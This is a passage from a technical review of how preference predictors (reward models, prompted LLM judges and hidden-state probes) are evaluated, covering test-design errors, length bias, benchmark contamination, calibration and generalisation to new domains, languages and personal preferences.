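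The strongest evidence for a link between forecasts and human preference comes from Arena's router. It was trained on people's votes, and people then voted on the responses it delivered. However, the evidence comes from Arena itself, which sells the idea, and it covers only the choice between generators, not the choice between drafts from one generator.

The link is weaker in the work of Hasanaliyev and colleagues and of Damani and colleagues. Each group used a reward model as the second model and measured success on chat by that same model's scores. If the reward model overvalues long answers, a router trained on it will send prompts to generators that write needlessly long answers, and this will register as an improvement in the evaluation.

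No one has tested whether SWIFT, POISE or the value neurons predict preference. Using them that way assumes that people choose the correct answer, which is often reasonable in mathematics but much less so in open-ended conversation. Norman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because newer judges had improved much more at finding correct answers than at predicting people's choices. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a generator's hidden states can also predict the noisier scores from rubrics and language-model judges.

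Some evidence suggests they can. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that hidden states in a generator's deeper layers are more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels. A direct test would train SWIFT's weighted average on human preference pairs and measure its pairwise accuracy on new pairs, both partway through the responses and after they are finished.

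## Checking that a measured accuracy is real

Mistakes in test design can change a measured accuracy more than most improvements to a predictor do. Kirin's study of the Ouro model is a useful example because its third version describes what was wrong with the first two. In all three, Kirin tested how well small predictors can use Ouro's hidden states to pick the preferred reply in HH-RLHF pairs.

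| Predictor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, a small network that compares both replies | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between the replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe that labels one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

Ouro runs its layers four times for every token. The evaluator and the version 2 probes read the hidden states from all four passes, but the version 3 figures for the two probes use only the last pass.

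### The order of the replies

The evaluator gives each pair one score, which is positive if it picks the first reply and negative if it picks the second. In version 1, Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but always put the preferred reply first in the test. A rerun of that test gave 94.9% accuracy, which dropped to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first, so the original test had mostly measured a preference for the first position.

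To correct for this, Kirin scored every pair in both orders. Let $s(c,r)$ be the score with the preferred reply first and $s(r,c)$ the score with it second. Each pair then has a content part and an order part:

$$\text{content}=\tfrac12\big[s(c,r)-s(r,c)\big],\qquad \text{order}=\tfrac12\big[s(c,r)+s(r,c)\big]$$

Suppose the scores are +1.8 and +0.9. The evaluator picks the first reply both times, so it is right once and wrong once. The content part is (1.8 − 0.9)/2 = 0.45 and the order part is (1.8 + 0.9)/2 = 1.35. Because the content part is positive, the evaluator favours the preferred reply once the advantage of first place is removed, and the pair counts as correct. The content part is right for 64.7% of pairs in the whole test set.

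Showing each test pair in a random order would have given an expected accuracy of only 57.1%, the average of 94.9% and 19.2%, because the advantage of first place would still decide many individual pairs. Counting a pair as a tie when the choice changes with the order gives the same 57.1%. The content part is more accurate because it also uses the size of the scores, which a judge that states only a choice doesn't provide.

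Version 1 did include a check for order. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs, found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, and took this as a sign that the evaluator was working properly. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check could not detect a constant advantage for the first reply. The same constant made training look as if it had peaked and then collapsed:

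| Passes over the training data | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The corrected figures do not show the peak, which Version 1 had attributed to a learning-rate schedule that happened to end training at the right time.

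Correcting for answer order can also lower a measured accuracy. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 language-model judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both orders raised the judges' mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%. But it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6% on LLMBar, a set designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive, because position bias had been partly hiding the judges' preference for longer answers.

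### The same pair in training and test

Linear probes are usually given each difference between two responses twice, as Δ and as −Δ. In version 1, Kirin created these rows first and then split the rows, rather than the pairs, between training and test. Some test rows were therefore exact negatives of training rows, which is how the probe reached 84.5%. A linear probe's score for −Δ is always the negative of its score for Δ, so a probe that has memorised a training row also gets that row's negative right.

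The same mistake pushed the other probe below chance. That probe learned to label single replies as preferred or rejected, and for 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data. Paired texts are identical except for the last reply and have opposite labels. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. Version 1 presented this as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. When Kirin split the data by pair and had both probes rank the same pairs, they scored 61.5% and 60.8%.

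An accuracy far below 50% is therefore as much a warning as a surprisingly high one. The direct test is to count the pairs that have rows on both sides of the split. There should be none. If the dataset has several pairs per prompt, as it does when pairs are made from rankings, it is safer to split by prompt.

Training on shuffled labels is another useful test, since it should give an accuracy of about 50%. The developer has to shuffle the labels of whole pairs before making the mirrored rows, so that the leak in version 1 would still show up as a high accuracy. Shuffling each row separately would hide the leak by breaking the link between a row and its mirror image.

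### Long texts cut at the wrong end

Version 2 fixed the split but made the linear probe look worse than it was. The probes' input was limited to 384 tokens, and the software cut the end off longer texts. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only at the end, so the cut made them identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were already identical, for a total of 649.

For an identical pair, the difference between the hidden states is zero, so the probe's score is zero. Version 2 counted a prediction as correct only if the score was above zero, so it treated all 649 identical pairs as errors and reported an accuracy of 56.5%. Counting each of these pairs as half correct adds about 4.1 percentage points, for an accuracy of 60.6%. Keeping the end of the text and cutting the beginning also gives 60.6%, and using only the last of Ouro's four passes gives 61.5%.

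Exact ties are the sign of this error, because a linear probe should almost never give two different texts the same score. Counting identical inputs after truncation tests for it. Cutting the beginning instead removes the opening of a long conversation, which may contain the original request.

### Comparing with length and other simple features

The simplest baseline is to always pick the longer reply, but a fitted combination of simple features can be harder to beat. On HH-RLHF, Kirin fitted a logistic regression to the differences between replies in length and in the overall size of their hidden states. This baseline's accuracy was 52.9%, 8.6 points below the linear probe's.

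Length matters much more on some other test sets. For each of eight benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier on part of the labels, using only the lengths of the two responses, and tested it on the rest. The classifier could therefore fit a preference for shorter responses as easily as one for longer responses. The table compares it with the average of the 50 judges and the average of probes on their hidden states.

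| Test set | Length only | Judges' verdicts, both orders | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

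The probes beat the judges' verdicts by the widest margins on the sets where length is most informative, so some of their advantage could come from length. To test this, the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict. The probes' accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels, so about half of their lead over chance remained. This is a stronger test than checking whether the probes beat a length rule, because a predictor can beat the rule and still get much of its accuracy from length.

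### Confidence intervals and ties

A test on a limited number of pairs gives only an estimate of accuracy. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 61.5% on 8,000 pairs has a margin of error of 1.1 points. Kirin got nearly the same interval, 60.5% to 62.6%, with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 8,000 pairs from the test set with replacement and recomputes the accuracy each time. An accuracy of 75% has a margin of 4.5 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and 13 points on the 42 that involve coding.

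Comparing two predictors on the same pairs requires an interval for the difference between their accuracies. Kirin trained one network to score each reply separately and another to read both replies together. They reached 64.9% and 65.6%, a difference of 0.7 points with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4. If the networks had been tested on separate samples of 8,000 pairs each, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 1.5 points instead of 0.7. Kirin had fixed the rule for interpreting the result before training the networks, and under that rule it remains unresolved whether reading both replies together improves accuracy.

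These intervals assume that the test pairs are a random sample. In version 1, Kirin found that people preferred the reply with the larger hidden state in only 43% of 500 pairs, compared with 52.3% of the full test set of 8,552 pairs. A random sample of 500 pairs would rarely differ from the full set by nine points, so the early sample was probably unrepresentative. The intervals also leave out variation between runs. Rerunning the evaluator with the same settings changed its accuracy by about half a point, possibly because of rounding.

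The rule for ties can matter more than any of this. A predictor that gives every response the same score is 50% accurate if a tie earns half a point, 0% accurate if ties count as errors, and 100% accurate if the program only checks that the preferred response scored at least as high as the other. The rule matters most for judges that rate in whole numbers.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the results, so that responses given a 70% chance of being preferred win 70% of the time. To test this, a developer groups held-out pairs by the probability given to the response predicted to win, then counts how often that response won. If the predicted winners in the 70% group won only 60% of the time, the predictor is overconfident.

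Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of 70%. Halving every score lowers this to 60% but doesn't change which response scores higher, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. A developer can therefore often improve calibration by multiplying all the scores by one number, chosen on held-out pairs. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a predictor is useful. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a predictor that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated.

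Confidence is most useful for deciding which pairs to send to people, which requires it to be higher on pairs the predictor gets right. On LLMBar, the probes' confidence worked well for this, but the judges' confidence was worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. With a target of 90% accuracy, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes could decide every RewardBench 2 pair and 88% of the easy RewardBench pairs without a person, but none of the difficult, more subjective sets.

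### What the public benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | What is compared | What decides the label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished user requests | One good response and three bad ones | Programs, language models and manual checks | 25% |
| RM-Bench | Earlier public benchmarks | Right and wrong responses in three styles | Answer keys, code tests and human checks | 50% |
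| JudgeBench | Exams, puzzles and contests | One right and one wrong answer | Answer keys and code tests | 50% for scores, 25% for judges |
| PPE Preference | Chatbot Arena users | Two models' answers | The user's vote | 50% |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. About 70% of the prompts are real requests to chatbots that had not been published before. The researchers checked them against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. In the first five areas, a predictor gets a point if it scores the good response above all three bad ones. The ties area uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers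 is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because they must rank the good response above three bad ones instead of one. A predictor that ranks the good response above each bad one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

The 96% accuracy of the length-only classifier is a more serious concern. Mukherjee and Sitaram say RewardBench 2 was built so that length predicts the label, but Malik and colleagues don't describe that aim. The pattern may be an unintended result of how Malik and colleagues generated the bad responses, or of how Mukherjee and Sitaram turned groups of four responses into pairs. Until someone determines the cause, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a predictor judges content.

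*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies the style of responses. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong responses, so that a predictor couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. In one example, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. One reward model scored the right response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response.

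Each response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones and the plainer style in the hard ones. A predictor that simply preferred the more elaborate style would score 100%, 50% and 0%, respectively. In tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 88.9%, 71.9% and 42.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%. These results show whether style can outweigh correctness, but not how much people like headings or detail when both answers are right.

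Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built JudgeBench by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keeping the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair therefore has one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The length-only classifier is only 52% accurate on these pairs, so length barely predicts which answer is right. However, the set may be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because it contains only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently.

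JudgeBench's scoring also makes judges hard to compare with reward models. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it changes its choice. A judge that guessed at random would be right both times in 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect its choice, and one that assigned scores at random would be right on 50% of pairs.

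Sets of real votes, such as PPE Preference, test agreement with users directly, although disagreement among users limits the accuracy a predictor can reach. Length also helps to predict Chatbot Arena votes, but those users may really care about length. Developers usually want to know what users will choose, and an accuracy measured with the influence of length removed would measure something else.

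### Overlap with training data

Anyone can download the pairs and labels of most public benchmarks, so developers may have trained a reward model on them, deliberately or by accident. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) argues that, for this reason, scores on these benchmarks can no longer be trusted. Wang also led the work on HelpSteer3-Preference, so he has a professional interest in how developers compare reward models.

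The essay responds to Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 40M model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks its developers used. Wang finds this suspicious because the benchmarks measure such different things. Across the models the Skywork team compared, scores on PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.03. The team had not released its training data, and one of its earlier datasets had overlapped with RewardBench. Filters that look for shared runs of words can also miss paraphrased questions and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

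Wang tested the suspicion on JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions, which require the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses, which should not change which answer is right.

| Skywork model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
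| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First version, Llama 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First version with overlap removed, Llama 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 40M model lost 21 pairs and the ordinary V2 Llama model lost 7. The difference of 14 is probably too large to be only chance, and it suggests that the 40M model had learned something specific to this question format. It doesn't prove that the model had trained on JudgeBench, since other datasets could contain the same format. The smaller drops may have an innocent explanation, which is that the repeated letters make the final answer easier to read. A reward model's score is taken at the end of the response, where those letters usually are.

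Liu, Zeng and colleagues have since reported stricter checks. They searched the prompts and both responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to discard common phrases, and found no real overlap. These checks could still miss a thorough paraphrase. Their results on private human judgements are better evidence because no public dataset could have contained those pairs, although the same team collected them. The ordinary V2 Llama model also leads on RewardBench 2, which came out only about a month before the model did, so there was little time for the benchmark's pairs to enter its training data. However, the model's lead over the Qwen3 version disappears on the newer RMGAP benchmark. The evidence suggests that the improvement is real, but its size on the older benchmarks is uncertain.

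Training on test questions can raise a model's score substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model whose training data included three copies of six reasoning benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. Those benchmarks test problem-solving rather than preference, so the effect on reward models could be larger or smaller.

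One remedy is to use only recent tests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits its evaluation to benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues' procedure can turn any new set of questions with checkable answers into pairs, so other researchers can replace old questions. Wang recommends labelling models by whether their training data are public, and keeping some benchmarks private. A private benchmark is harder to train on, but outsiders can't check its labels or find out whether length alone predicts them. Developers can avoid that problem by collecting their own test pairs, which they can keep private and still inspect.

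## Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar material

Developers usually fit a probe to labels from the task at hand, but they often use a downloaded reward model or a prompted judge unchanged. A difference in accuracy between these predictors can therefore reflect the labels as much as the method. This matters most when a developer applies a predictor to new topics, users or languages, for which labels may not exist yet.

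### Probes, reward models and a prompted judge in 95 settings

*JudgeBreak* is the broadest comparison so far, with 95 settings covering creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres of writing. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge prompted without examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

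The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings but led by eight points on average, so they must have won some by large margins. If the wins and the averages refer to the same rivals, the probes led by at least 17 points on average where they won. On specialised material such as academic reviews and advertising copy, for instance, they scored 85%, compared with 57% for the alternatives.

The gap between probes and reward models was widest on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 criteria. The probes were 96% accurate and the reward models 11% to 15%, because the reward models tended to score the worse text higher on every criterion. *JudgeBreak* describes this as an 80-point gap, but reversing the reward models' scores would make them 85% to 89% accurate and narrow the gap to 7 to 11 points. A developer would need only a handful of labels to discover that the scores need reversing.

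The reversal on all 14 criteria suggests that a single feature separates the better texts from the worse ones throughout the dataset. That feature could be length, polish, or whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Using a popular reward model to judge fiction is risky, but a model with low scores may still have information about what the experts liked.

### Giving every predictor the same labels

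The comparison in *JudgeBreak* gives the probes an advantage. The researchers chose the layer for the probes by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest, so the probes had labels from the settings in which they were compared. GPT-5.4 had no examples. *JudgeBreak* attributes the reward models' weaker results to their original training data, which suggests that the researchers used them as released.

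The researchers used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, to improve the instructions for the GPT-5.4 judge. This narrowed the gap with the probes on some tasks, but the judge still trailed them on the hardest creative and specialised material. Its choices also still depended on the order of the responses.

A test is fairer when every method uses the same model and labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran such a test with four judges and 256 human labels. They compared fine-tuning the judge with LoRA to training a probe that converts each layer's hidden state into a provisional verdict and learns how much weight to give each layer.

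| Test set | Judge's own verdict | Probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Average | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |

Fine-tuning gained about twice as much as the probe did. A difference of that size would eliminate the probes' lead in the settings of *JudgeBreak*. But this test used a weak type of probe. Across eight benchmarks, probes that read the full hidden states were on average 2.7 points more accurate than probes of that type.

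With 3,349 labels, the result was the opposite. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B and tested it on 590 pairs. The fine-tuned judge scored 65.9%, the probe 75.3% and the original judge 70.0%. But they used an unadjusted standard training recipe, and fine-tuning lowered the judge's accuracy on safety pairs from 71.6% to 56.9%. The probe got roughly 55 more pairs right than the fine-tuned judge, and safety pairs account for 31 of them. The probe's lead over the original judge is also less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of it comes from RewardBench 2, where response length alone predicts 96% of the labels.

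Both experiments trained the judge to write a verdict, so neither shows how well a Bradley-Terry reward model would have done with the same labels. LitBench provides some evidence for creative writing, where a small reward model trained on Reddit votes beat every prompted judge. A reward model tuned on labels from each setting in *JudgeBreak* would probably average well above 70.1% and might match the probes where labels are plentiful.

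### Why results for probes vary so much

Reported accuracies for probes range from below 60% to 96%, mostly because the test material differs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged 55% on JudgeBench and 91% on RewardBench 2. They were trained on the same 50 judges, so the difference must come from the pairs and their labels.

Noisy labels limit every method. In *JudgeBreak*, no predictor exceeded 57% accuracy on PRISM, whose raters come from many cultures, or on Chatbot Arena votes tied to creativity. Disagreement between raters may prevent higher accuracy, or the predictors may all lack the same information, such as which user is judging.

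In *JudgeBreak*, the choice of layer made an average difference of eight points, as much as the probes' lead over the alternatives. *Beyond the Surface* finds that middle and upper layers often agree with human judgments better than the last layer does. The best layer differed between architectures, so a developer has to search again for each new model.

Choosing the layer with the highest score can inflate a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a developer tests each of them on the same 100 pairs. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 67.5% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. A developer can avoid it by testing the chosen layer on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

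The size of the model being probed seems to matter less. In *JudgeBreak*, choosing the layer helped on six models from four families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the tests by Mukherjee and Sitaram, the weakest quarter of the judges averaged 50% with their own verdicts and 65% with probes, which narrowed the gap to the strongest quarter from 17 points to 8. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the best prompted judge was not the model with the best probe. On HH-RLHF, Kirin's 61.5% with a model of 2.6 billion parameters is six points above the average for Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 mostly larger models, although the training samples were different.

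Probes also depend on training data close to the test material. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lost 29 points of accuracy when they applied it to RewardBench 2. Length is a likely cause, because the better response in adversarial LLMBar pairs is usually the shorter one, and a probe that has learned to prefer shorter responses will fail where the longer one is better. When they held out each of eight benchmarks in turn and trained on the other seven, the probes beat the judges' own verdicts on only one. They report a three-point gain for one version that pooled several datasets.

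Maiya and colleagues' probes transferred better to new domains, perhaps because contrasting opposite verdicts removes much of what is specific to a dataset.

### New prompts and real users' votes

Reward models and judges learn from broader data than most probes, so both may hold up better on prompts from the public. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations, tested both on the same Chatbot Arena votes. On English prompts, ensembles of prompted judges agreed with users about 69% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. InternLM2-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, reached 63.4%, and Nemotron-4, with 340 billion, reached 61.6%. Reward models have since caught up, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 reaching 77.3%.

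A more recent test shows how far accuracy can fall on other votes from the same site. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Arena's proprietary reward model with the public Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B. Both models scored the same pairs, limited to those in which the user had chosen a winner. Random guessing would again score 50%.

| Type of prompt | Public model | Arena's own model |
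|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other specialist subjects | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 59.6% | 74.2% |

The public model scored 70.6% on PPE Preference, 11 points more than on these everyday requests. The two sets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. Newer models may also give answers that are closer in quality, which would make the choices harder to predict. There were only 376 pairs for everyday requests and 120 for mathematics, but sampling error is too small to explain the 15-point gap between the two reward models on everyday requests.

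Arena's model learned from more than five million human preference pairs, so these votes were familiar material for it. It is also four times as large as the public model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of relevant data from the effect of size. Some of the researchers also work at Arena. The result is still relevant to the 57% plateau in *JudgeBreak*. Votes on everyday requests are partly predictable with enough data from the same site, so votes on creative requests might be too.

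Reward models that differ in accuracy can rank language models very differently. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models by each reward model's preferences and compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards. For coding, mathematics and other specialist subjects, the rank correlations with the leaderboards were 0.85 to 0.87 for Arena's reward model and 0.25 to 0.54 for the public reward model.

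### Pairs chosen because reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for prompts on which reward models behave differently. They rewrote questions from six public benchmarks to make them harder and less familiar, and collected answers from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers, and the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models A and B, they then picked the pairs of responses with the largest value of

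$$\Big|\big[s_A(x,y_1)-s_A(x,y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(x,y_1)-s_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rescaled scores. If A gives the two responses 0.9 and 0.3, and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the value is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Ten pairs for each of the 45 combinations of reward models make 450 contests. Claude Sonnet 4, not a person, decided which response was better.

An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its contests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 had led on RewardBench 2 but came last here, agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its contests. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate how well the Llama model handles unfamiliar prompts.

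If two reward models pick opposite responses, one of them has to be right, so the average score over all ten must be close to 50% (it is 49.9%). A score of 24.9% therefore means that the model is usually wrong when it disagrees sharply with another reward model, not that it is wrong on three-quarters of ordinary prompts.

The rescaling may also favour some models. A few extreme scores can squeeze the rest of a model's scores into a narrow band, so that most responses score almost the same. The largest discrepancies will then be on pairs where the other model's scores are furthest apart, and the other model is more likely to be right on those. People would have to judge the same 450 pairs before anyone could conclude that the older model predicts human preferences better.

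### Requests that call for different styles

A predictor can also fail on a familiar topic when the user wants something unusual. *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 groups of four responses. Language models wrote the four to differ clearly in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they were. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that only that response would suit. In one group about armed robbery, a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term at a safety workshop for teenagers.

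The best of 24 predictors picked the right one of four responses 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four subject areas.

| Predictor | Pairs (chance 50%) | Best of four (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Implicit reward from Tulu 3 DPO, 8B | 55.4% | 31.1% |
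| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of a favourable verdict | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all responses judged together | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate written ratings | 43.8% | 20.0% |

A score of 49% is a smaller drop than it seems, because the model has to rank the correct response above all three alternatives. A predictor that is right on 70% of pairs would do this only 34% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors cluster, so the model does well on some prompts and badly on others.

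The three results for Qwen2.5-7B differ by up to 23 points on pairs, even though they come from the same weights. Written ratings fall below chance because the benchmark counts ties as errors. The token probabilities show that the model can judge style to some extent, but a developer who tested only the written ratings would conclude that it can't. The two Tulu models also share a base model, and the separate reward model beats the implicit reward by about seven points on pairs.

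*RMGAP* measures whether a predictor responds to a preference stated in the prompt. It provides little evidence about people who write the same prompt but want different responses. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, and people inspected a fifth of the groups. The 49.27% therefore measures how well a predictor matches styles to requests, not how often it would agree with a user.

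### Preferences that belong to one person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure how well reward models handle personal preferences. Its 2,830 questions cover the arts, lifestyle and society, and each comes with a list of points that the particular user wanted addressed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addressed the points and another that deliberately avoided them.

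| Predictor | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Best of five personalised reward models, Llama 8B | 60.0% | 67.3% | 67.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and no predictor reached 76% in any subject. The model that wrote all the responses had the highest scores, and having written them may make it better at detecting what they omit.

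In the main test, the general reward models and judges saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user. They still did much better than chance, so the preferred responses must have had qualities that most people would like. Ma and colleagues also attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between personal and general preferences. Annotators rated the preferred responses 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with about 3.4 points higher on the personal criteria.

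Reward models designed for personalisation did worse than most general ones. This is weak evidence against personalisation, because some of these methods learn a person's taste from several questions and the benchmark has only one per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. Adding a user's history to the input of an ordinary reward model also lowered its accuracy, because the model had not been trained to use that kind of text.

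### Other languages and cultures

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test with 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, written in each culture's own language. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A predictor has to pick the one appropriate response out of four. The other three come from models that received reference material for the wrong cultural context. Random guessing would score 25%.

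| Predictor | Kind | English | Average of the nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted judge | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 77.5% | 70.3% |

Overall, the best judge scored 76.5% and the best reward model 73.0%. The reward models scored higher than the judges in English but lower in the other languages. English dominates most public preference data, so this pattern would fit if fine-tuning on preference pairs helps mainly on similar material. A large language model is trained on text in many languages, and prompting it to judge doesn't change what it learned. But the best judge is also almost nine times the size of the best reward model, which could explain part of its lead.

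Safety was the easiest of the four areas and values the hardest. Zhang and colleagues also changed the text to see what affected the scores. For most reward models, surface features such as wording or an explicit mention of a culture affected the score more than the cultural content did, so a response can score well by naming the right country while getting its customs wrong.

The preferred responses in this test follow reference material, including answers to the World Values Survey. For each culture, three annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed more than 80% of the time. The scores show whether a predictor recognises what is typical of a culture, but an individual from that culture might choose differently.

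Probes did no better on two sets of ratings from India, which Mukherjee and Sitaram used to test whether hidden states help when a judge rates one response at a time. The rank correlation with human ratings was −0.006 for the judges' written scores and 0.017 for the probes on the first set, and 0.013 and −0.053 on the second. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this to confirm that probes offer no advantage where length and position can't bias the judge. But every correlation was close to zero, so the simpler reading is that neither method worked. Each set had only 80 ratings, so a modest advantage for either method would have been hard to detect.

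### Comparisons still missing on equal terms

Reward models and implicit rewards are the best-matched comparison, because Razin and colleagues gave both the same base model and preference pairs.

Probes and Bradley-Terry reward models still need a similar test across a wide range of material. A researcher could take the human preference pairs for each setting in *JudgeBreak*, fit a probe to Qwen3-32B, and fine-tune the same model as a reward model on the same pairs. Arena has trained a reward model based on Qwen3-32B, so fine-tuning a model of that size is practical. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs would show whether the reward model becomes more accurate than the probe, and at roughly how many pairs.

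The same two predictors should then be tested on material new to both. *RMGAP*, *Personalized RewardBench* and the test of cultural awareness compare reward models with judges, and *RMGAP* adds implicit rewards. None of their main comparisons includes a probe on an ordinary language model. A probe trained on general preference pairs might transfer better than a reward model because the underlying model stays unchanged, or it might transfer worse, as the probes moved between benchmarks did.

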